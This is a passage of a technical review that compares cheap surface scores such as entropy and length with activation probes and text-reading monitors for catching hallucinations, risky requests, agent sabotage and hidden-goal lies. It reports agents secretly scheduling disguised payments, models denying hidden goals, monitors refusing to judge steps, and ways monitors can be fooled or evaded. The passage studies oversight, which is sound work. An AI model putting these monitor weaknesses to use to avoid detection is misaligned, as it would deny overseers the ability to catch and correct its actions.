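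$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \ell\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

The function $\ell$ is the loss described above. The first sum covers every token $i$, with weight $c_i$ equal to 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The second sum covers every entity $s$ and uses only its highest token score. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later only has to give a high score to one token in each fabricated entity.

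They also trained a stronger version that adds small adjustable components, called adapters, to the language model's layers. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Score | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
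| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact, token entropy caught 30% of the fabricated entities, the linear probe caught 65%, and the probe with adapters caught 72%.

The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the other scores used none. The linear probe's lead over entropy was larger on HealthBench (0.226), which was not in the training data, than on LongFact (0.155), so familiar prompts don't explain the gap. Shared labelling errors could explain part of it. If Claude tends to reject true but obscure details, a probe trained on its labels can learn to do the same and score well on a test with the same bias.

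Entropy is more competitive on short questions. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.938 on TriviaQA and beat the linear probe, which scored 0.918.

Adapters change the model's own answers unless the developer prevents it. A penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities kept the 8B model's answers almost unchanged and still gave an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact.

Even the best of these probes falls short of what most operators would need. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's score crossed a threshold and replaced the answer with "I don't know". Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard factual test, and got fewer than 30% of those right. Using the monitor to reduce false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones.

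### Why entropy does worse in long answers

A trivia question has one right answer, and Obeso and colleagues scored only the tokens that gave the answer. High entropy on those tokens usually means the model is choosing between rival answers. In a long text, the model also chooses which facts to mention. If it knows 20 court rulings on free speech and is equally likely to cite any of them, the entropy is about 3 nats, even though all 20 are real. The LongFact prompts make this worse by asking for as many details and examples as possible.

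Fabricated details can also have low entropy. Once a model has invented a witness, it can repeat the name later in the answer with near certainty. Mason and Anand found that invented citations can have low entropy too.

Entropy also gets less help from question difficulty when answers are long. Among short questions, a monitor can do well by detecting which ones are hard for the model. A long answer contains both true and false details about the same subject, so the monitor has to tell them apart.

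Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, found an even wider gap. On LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B, entropy scored 0.512 and perplexity 0.462, while a linear probe scored 0.902 and a small neural-network probe 0.953.

Entropy probably did so much worse than in the other study because Liang and Wang scored individual tokens instead of whole entities. Suppose a model invents a judge called Madero, and the name takes two tokens, "Mad" and "ero", with entropies of 2.5 and 0.1 nats. Entity scoring gives the whole name its highest token entropy, 2.5. Token scoring gives the fabricated "ero" only 0.1, while a harmless "However" at the start of the next sentence might get 2.8. A probe can learn from its labels that "ero" completes a suspicious name, but entropy only measures how spread out the next-token probabilities were.

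Liang and Wang's exact figures may be unreliable. The accuracy they report for each probe equals its AUROC to four decimal places, which suggests a reporting error. They trained their probes on Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers in two of the four test sets. In one of those, TriviaQA, entropy scored 0.309, far below the 0.938 that Obeso and colleagues measured for the same Llama model's answers. The LongFact result agrees with Obeso and colleagues' result on the direction of the gap, so the direction is more convincing than the size.

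### Short answers

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, compared token statistics with several trained detectors on four sets of questions. They used Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Averaged over the three models, the AUROCs were:

| Score | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.666 | 0.722 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.707 | 0.654 | 0.697 | 0.663 |
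| Semantic entropy probe | 0.679 | 0.677 | 0.643 | 0.741 |
| SAPLMA | 0.772 | 0.716 | 0.793 | 0.788 |
| TriLens | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.869 |

Access to activations doesn't guarantee a better monitor. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, beat length-normalised entropy in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.087. But the semantic entropy probe, which estimates semantic entropy from hidden states without sampling extra answers, did worse than length-normalised entropy in seven of the 12.

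TriLens, which did best overall, also uses entropy, but from inside the network. At each layer it takes three intermediate results and converts each into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. It then gives the entropy of each set of probabilities to a small classifier, which makes 84 values for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The final layer's entropy can be low for a false answer even when entropy was higher at earlier layers.

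For HaluEval and SQuAD2, Yang and colleagues used ready-made right and wrong answers, so the detectors measured how a model processes someone else's text rather than catching the model's own mistakes.

### Risky conversations and dangerous requests

Papers on unsafe behaviour often compare probes with "black-box" monitors. This term covers any monitor that doesn't use the model's activations, from a word count to a frontier model that reads the whole conversation. In the studies below, it nearly always means a second language model. Whether a probe does better or worse than that model, we can't infer how it would compare with a surface feature such as a token count.

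*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled the test data, which included medical notes, mental-health discussions and conversations involving tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these unfamiliar datasets, about the same as text-reading models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the compute.

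A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best text-reading model caught 55%. Extra training on labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run raised its average AUROC above that of the best prompted model, and as few as 32 examples helped. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the text-reading models this extra training.

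This probe detects risky situations but doesn't check how the model behaves in them. A question about chest pain is high-stakes even if the model answers it perfectly, so the operator can use an alarm only to decide where to look more closely.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic looked for requests about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and had to turn many token scores into one score per prompt. Averaging the hidden states works badly when a long prompt contains only a few dangerous words. Their better method scores each token and keeps a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest score $s_t$:

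$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$$

The prompt's score is the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. Suppose 990 tokens of a prompt score 0.05 and the other ten, all consecutive, score 0.9. The plain average is 0.06, barely above a harmless prompt's, but the moving average reaches 0.9.

The moving-average probe performed between two separate classifiers that use about 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer did better, matching a classifier that uses 25% while using about 4% by an illustrative estimate. The study covers only incoming prompts, so it doesn't show whether probes can recognise a harmful answer. The attackers who wrote some of the test prompts were also trying to defeat other defences, and an attacker who targeted only the probe might do better.

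### Sabotage by agents

*Telling FIBS* tested probes on agents with a hidden second task. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to pay back friends after a holiday, and secret instructions lead the agent to schedule an extra payment of 5,000 disguised as resort fees. Each step from the first sabotage onwards counts as bad. Steps before it, and all steps in runs without secret instructions, count as good.

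The probes were trained on 152,980 labelled conversations, most of them artificial, in which a model does or doesn't contradict something established earlier. To score an agent's step, the monitor adds a question such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" and fills in the answer, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The difference between the probe's two scores is the risk score. This takes a little extra computation at each step, so the method isn't purely passive.

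One of the strongest designs, called EFC, uses averages and correlations of activations from six layers. The table gives the share of bad steps caught on BashArena, a set of system administration tasks, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the text | The agent's own model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No alarms possible |
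| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

The AUROCs for the Qwen agent were much closer, at 0.980 for the probe and 0.976 for Haiku. AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, most of which are far too high for an operator to use.

The test favoured the probe in several ways. The text-reading monitors had access to the agent's actions but not its reasoning or secret instructions, while the probe used activations from an agent that had received those instructions. Detecting the instructions alone wouldn't produce a high score, because the steps before the sabotage come from the same runs. But an agent that sabotages a task on its own initiative would have no such instructions in its input, so the probe might have less to detect.

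Haiku also refused to judge some steps, and the researchers counted each refusal as maximum suspicion. GPT-6.1 Sol couldn't raise any alarms at the 1% limit on BashArena, because more than 1% of good steps either got its maximum score or were blocked by its provider. Part of the probe's lead over these two monitors therefore comes from the restrictions companies place on their models.

On SHADE-Arena, the other set of tasks, Sol narrowly beat EFC on Kimi K3's runs, catching 65.1% of bad steps against 64.5%. The best kind of probe also depended on the agent. On Kimi K3, a set of simple linear probes caught only 16.4%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes did best with 45.6%, and EFC caught 29.1%. An operator would need labelled runs from the agent being monitored to choose between them.

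A false positive rate of 1% per step can still be too high. The Qwen agent's BashArena runs averaged 66 steps. If false alarms were independent, about half of harmless runs of that length would trigger at least one.

### Lies that the text can't reveal

Probes have a clear advantage over text statistics when a lie and an honest answer look the same. *Telling FIBS* used models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models can give the same denial, which is a lie from one and the truth from the other. Any statistic of the text alone would score both denials equally, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

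Across eight models with hidden goals, the probes scored above 0.90 on five, about 0.82 on two and 0.63 on one. Earlier, *Did you lie?* found probes ineffective in the same kind of test. The newer probes had more capacity and far more training data, so the earlier failure may reflect weak probes more than a basic limit of probing.

Token probabilities did about as well as the probe here. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the log-probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. An operator with access to log-probabilities may therefore get much of the probe's benefit without reading the activations, but would have to ask an extra question. On the sabotage tasks, the best probe caught more than this method did.

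Probes depend on what the model treats as true when it answers. One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied this goal to business customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model's persona for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal.

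### What has the probe learned?

A probe can use anything in the hidden states that correlates with the label, including style and topic. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two published deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B. The test prompts led a model to produce false or deceptive-sounding sentences without trying to deceive anyone, so every alarm was false.

Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses in which the model was openly sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only" or recited an actor's line. They flagged fewer than 36% of responses in which the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of responses and the other flagged 4%.

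An operator whose users write fiction or tell jokes could therefore get many false alarms. However, Gupta and colleagues tested only two probes, trained on fairly narrow data, and warn that others may behave differently. They also averaged scores over whole responses, although one of the probes was trained on unfinished statements, and this mismatch may have added some errors.

McKenzie and colleagues found that individual words could cause similar mistakes. Their probe flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed "emergency". Jokes and phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could make it miss real risks. A word count has the same weakness, but an operator can see which word triggered the alarm, whereas finding the cause with a probe takes experiments like these.

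Models can also learn to evade probes if developers train against them, as they can with surface features.

### A new model needs a new probe

The weights in $\mathbf{w}$ apply to one layer of one model. After an update, the numbers in the hidden state may represent something else, so the developer has to collect new activations and train again. The developer can compute length and entropy the same way for any model that returns them, but their thresholds, and sometimes their direction, change.

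The labelled text is easier to reuse. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. Their probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A customer who can't see a rented model's activations could therefore pass its answers through an open-weight model that has a probe, but running a second model loses most of the savings.

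The type of text a probe is trained on matters more. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Short trivia answers are the cheapest to label, but they are a poor substitute for long answers as training data when the monitor has to check long reports.

### Where is the length baseline?

None of the six studies that compare probes with other monitors lists length alone among its main baselines:

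| Study | Token statistics compared | Text-reading models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Entropy, perplexity, semantic entropy | The same model judging its own sentences |
| Liang and Wang | Entropy, perplexity | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Entropy, perplexity | None |
| McKenzie and colleagues | None | Prompted and specially trained models |
| Cunningham and colleagues | None | Smaller classifiers and the main model |
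| *Telling FIBS* | Log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after an added question | Several frontier models and the agent itself |

The omission matters most for HaluEval, where Namjoo and colleagues' six features of style and length scored higher than any detector in Yang and colleagues' comparison. TriLens may detect more than style and length on that dataset, but its score isn't enough to show that.

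Entity length could also affect the tests on long answers. Obeso and colleagues score each entity by its highest-scoring token, so an entity with more tokens has more chances to score high. If invented names and citations tend to be longer than real ones, token count alone would predict some of the errors.

The studies that include length give probes mixed support. In Janiak and colleagues' tests on Mistral, the activation-based Eigenscore did no better than the length of a single answer. One of Althoubi's probes stayed close to chance after he removed the effect of length.

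For sabotage, *Telling FIBS* balanced its training data for length and number of messages, which makes it harder for a probe to learn those shortcuts. But in the tests, the bad steps in a run come after the good steps that precede the sabotage, so a simple count of steps might score above chance. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the probes' success on these tasks a step counter could match.

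## When is a cheap monitor worth running?

A cheap monitor is worth running when a false alarm has minor consequences, for example because it only triggers a second check, or when an operator wants to follow averages over thousands of outputs. It is a poor choice as the only safeguard where one miss could do serious harm. An operator can't determine which situation applies from AUROC alone.

### From AUROC to alarms

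Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad, and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%. Assume that the risk scores of good and bad outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, with the bad curve $d$ standard deviations higher. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because AUROC compares two random scores, and the difference between two scores varies $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as one score does.

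Mason and Anand measured an AUROC of 0.757 for entropy, which corresponds to $d = 0.99$. A threshold that flags 1% of good outputs is 2.33 standard deviations above the good average and 1.34 above the bad average. If scores follow a bell curve, 9% of bad outputs score above that threshold, so the monitor catches about 90 of the 1,000 bad outputs. It also raises 990 false alarms among the 99,000 good ones.

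The same steps for an AUROC of 0.965, the highest that Althoubi measured for length, give a much better alarm:

| | AUROC 0.757 | AUROC 0.965 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two averages | 0.99 | 2.56 |
| Threshold compared with the bad average | 1.34 above | 0.24 below |
| Bad outputs caught | about 90 | about 590 |
| False alarms | 990 | 990 |
| Total alarms | about 1,080 | about 1,580 |
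| Alarms per bad output caught | 12 | 2.7 |

Whether the weaker monitor is useful depends on what the operator does with its alarms. It misses 91% of the bad outputs, and 11 of every 12 alarms are false. But people who check 1,080 flagged outputs would find about 90 bad ones, eight times as many as the 11 or so they would find by checking 1,080 outputs at random.

Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so a monitor can catch more or less than bell curves would predict. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested monitors that use activation probes. One that also used the text had an AUROC of 0.957 for recognising high-stakes requests. Its threshold was meant to keep false alarms below 5% but turned out to be stricter, with false alarms on only 0.7% of the other requests. The monitor still caught 64% of high-stakes requests, while two bell curves with the same AUROC would have given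 48% at that false alarm rate.

Another monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted. Its AUROC was 0.922, which would give a detection rate of 64% at a false positive rate of 5% if the scores followed bell curves. It detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. This was partly because the AUROC covered single attempts, while the 5% limit applied to sets of up to ten attempts at the same task. One high score among ten harmless attempts counted as a false alarm, so the threshold had to be higher.

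A monitor can also become more useful while its AUROC falls. In an exploratory test from the same study, training a refusal predictor to do well at low false positive rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. With the false positive rate limited to 10%, it caught 81% of refusals, up from 78%, and raised fewer false alarms. But a version trained for a 5% limit did worse than the original. For their own comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues used a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

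### Checking a fixed share of answers

Mason and Anand measured how much an operator gains by checking a fixed share of answers, using the 800 responses in their fabrication test. A score ranked the responses, a checker examined the riskiest 10%, 20% or 30%, and the system replaced any fabrication the checker found with a statement that it couldn't answer. Without checks, 75.8% of the responses were right. The percentages after checking were as follows, with a calculated column for picking at random:

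| Share checked | Random | Length | Entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| 20% | 80.6 | 82.8 | 86.7 | 87.7 |
| 30% | 83.1 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 91.8 |

At the smallest budget, length is only one percentage point better than chance. About 27 of the 80 longest responses were wrong, compared with an expected 19 in a random sample of 80 and 47 in a sample selected by entropy. Length would probably do better if this test had not balanced response lengths. Exporting entropy added about 2.4% to the cost of running the model, so entropy is good value here.

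These gains are larger than most operators should expect, because half of the questions had no answer the model could know. The models were wrong 24.2% of the time, so a checker had plenty of errors to find, and entropy could also do well just by flagging the unanswerable questions. "I can't answer" is the correct response to those questions, but a customer with an answerable tax question still needs someone to work out the answer.

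Checking a tenth of the responses found 24% of all errors when the responses were chosen by entropy and 14% when they were chosen by length. If those shares held at a lower error rate, with the model wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would rise from 95% to 96.2% with entropy, 95.7% with length and 95.5% with random checks.

### Choosing between answers or models

Operators can also use a confidence score to choose among several answers, without any human checks. They usually combine repeated samples by majority vote, but could give confident samples more weight. Althoubi tried seven such weightings on every model and benchmark in his study, for a total of 280 combinations. None beat the plain majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

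Weighting the votes rarely changes the winning answer. If five samples answer "12" and three answer "15", then "15" wins only if its samples have an average weight more than 1.67 times that of the other five. If all eight agree, weighting can't change the result. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Althoubi didn't test discarding low-confidence samples before the vote, so that might still work.

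Sending hard questions to a larger model failed in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). Ding collected 50 answers per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1 on difficult science and mathematics problems. A simulated router started with a small model and passed a question to a larger one when the sampled answers disagreed.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 0.30 |
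| Always the middle model | 0.40 |
| Always the largest model | 0.33 |
| Route at random, best setting | 0.34 |
| Route by agreement, best setting | 0.36 |
| Perfect routing | 0.44 |

Routing by agreement score beat random routing, so the score carried some information. The router lost to the middle model because it sent its hardest questions to a model that was more consistent but no more accurate. Escalation can help only if the larger model is better on the questions it receives, and no confidence score for the smaller model can show that. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current operator may have a large model that is better, but it is still worth comparing the router with always using one model.

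The same agreement score worked well for saving compute, which a score can do without being good enough to justify trust in an answer. When Ding simulated stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus, the system needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### A cheap score before an expensive check

In two-stage monitoring, a cheap filter scores every output and sends only some of them to an expensive check, such as a second language model or a person. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, in which a simple filter rejected most of the candidates. If the filter costs $c_1$ per output, the full check costs $c_2$, and the filter passes on a share $f$, the average cost is

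$$c_1 + f\,c_2$$

The filter can tolerate many false alarms because each one only triggers an extra check. McKenzie and colleagues tested this kind of filtering directly in their high-stakes probe study. Their probe scored every conversation, a language model also scored the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores for those conversations. Using a specially trained 8B Llama model on 40% of the conversations worked as well as using it on all of them. Across the combinations they tested, the same performance typically took two to three times less compute.

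Even a 1B model that did worse than the probe improved the results when combined with it, which suggests that the two monitors made different mistakes. The exception was the strongest text-reading model, a prompted 70B Llama. Adding the probe didn't improve on the Llama's best score, though the combination came close with a fraction of the compute.

Selecting cases near the median suited this test because half of the conversations were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the groups. If only 1% of an operator's traffic is bad, an output with a median score is almost certainly fine, and the doubtful cases are near the top of the ranking.

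Anthropic uses a filter of that kind against attempts to get help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a model that uses roughly three times as much compute. This system used 5.4 times less compute than their earlier single classifier. A more efficient large classifier alone cut compute threefold, so adding the filter roughly halved what remained. The final version, which uses an activation probe as the filter, flagged 0.05% of production traffic and used over 40 times less compute than the single classifier.

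The filters in these systems are probes or small models. A surface feature would take as little compute, but how much it could save depends heavily on its AUROC. Suppose the operator wants the filter to send 90% of the bad outputs to the full check. Under the bell-curve assumption, a filter with an AUROC of 0.965 has to send about 11% of all traffic, while one with an AUROC of 0.757 has to send 62%. The weaker filter therefore avoids only 38% of the full checks and still misses a tenth of the bad outputs.

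In a two-stage system, the stronger monitor never sees what the filter passes as safe, so it can't correct the filter's misses. This matters most against attackers, who need to fool only the filter. Surface features are easy to manipulate, since a user can ask for a short answer with no hedging.

### What does a miss cost?

The same score can be adequate for one use and dangerous for another:

| Use | If the monitor misses | If it raises a false alarm |
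|---|---|---|
| Triage: choosing what staff check | An error gets through, as it would have without the monitor | Staff waste one check |
| Trend-watching over many outputs | The operator notices a problem late | Someone investigates for nothing |
| Abstention: withholding doubtful answers | A user gets a wrong answer | A user loses a right one |
| Blocking dangerous actions | The harm may be irreversible | Legitimate work stops |

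**Triage** is the least demanding use of a monitor, which only has to find bad outputs at a higher rate than random checks do. With the weaker monitor in the worked example, staff check 12 outputs for each bad one they find. That is worthwhile if letting a bad output through costs more than 12 times as much as a check. The unflagged outputs still include 910 bad ones, so staff shouldn't treat them as approved.

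A monitor can track trends even when its individual scores are unreliable, because random errors cancel in an average. Suppose a classifier estimates each answer's chance of being right, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.006, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.72 from one week to the next is clearly more than noise.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested this on nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They summarised the entropy of each answer in a few statistics, trained a small classifier on two science and mathematics benchmarks, and used its average prediction to estimate accuracy on eight others. With one very easy and one very hard training benchmark, the average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS-20B. These errors were almost unrelated to how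 well the classifier separated individual right and wrong answers.

Accuracy depended heavily on the training data. With a single training benchmark, the median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model. On ordinary chat conversations, the estimates closely followed a judge model's quality ratings for only four of the nine models. Averaging also can't remove an error that affects every output. If an update makes a model more confident in everything it writes, entropy will fall and the chart will show an improvement that didn't happen. Regularly checking a small random sample of outputs would reveal this.

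**Abstention** needs a reliable probability as well as a good ranking. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $L$, answering is better than staying silent only when the chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{L}{1+L}$$

When a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. High agreement among the model's samples doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy. Ding found that GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed. In a smaller test with 48 questions, the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

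Abstaining also withholds right answers from users. At the 1% false positive rate in the worked example, the weaker monitor withholds 11 right answers for each wrong one, and the stronger monitor withholds fewer than two.

Blocking outputs is the hardest use for a monitor because it requires both few misses and very few false alarms. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.757 would have to block 62% of all traffic to stop 90% of the bad outputs. Even one with an AUROC of 0.965 would have to block 11%, over 200 times the share that Anthropic's final system flagged.

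The monitor must also raise the alarm before the harm occurs. In the mathematics tests by Schirmer and colleagues, simple threshold monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, even when a separate model scored each step. A warning at that point can still save a reader from a bad answer, but it can't undo a payment that an agent has already made. Before actions like payments, the operator needs a permission rule or a full check, even when the surface score is low.
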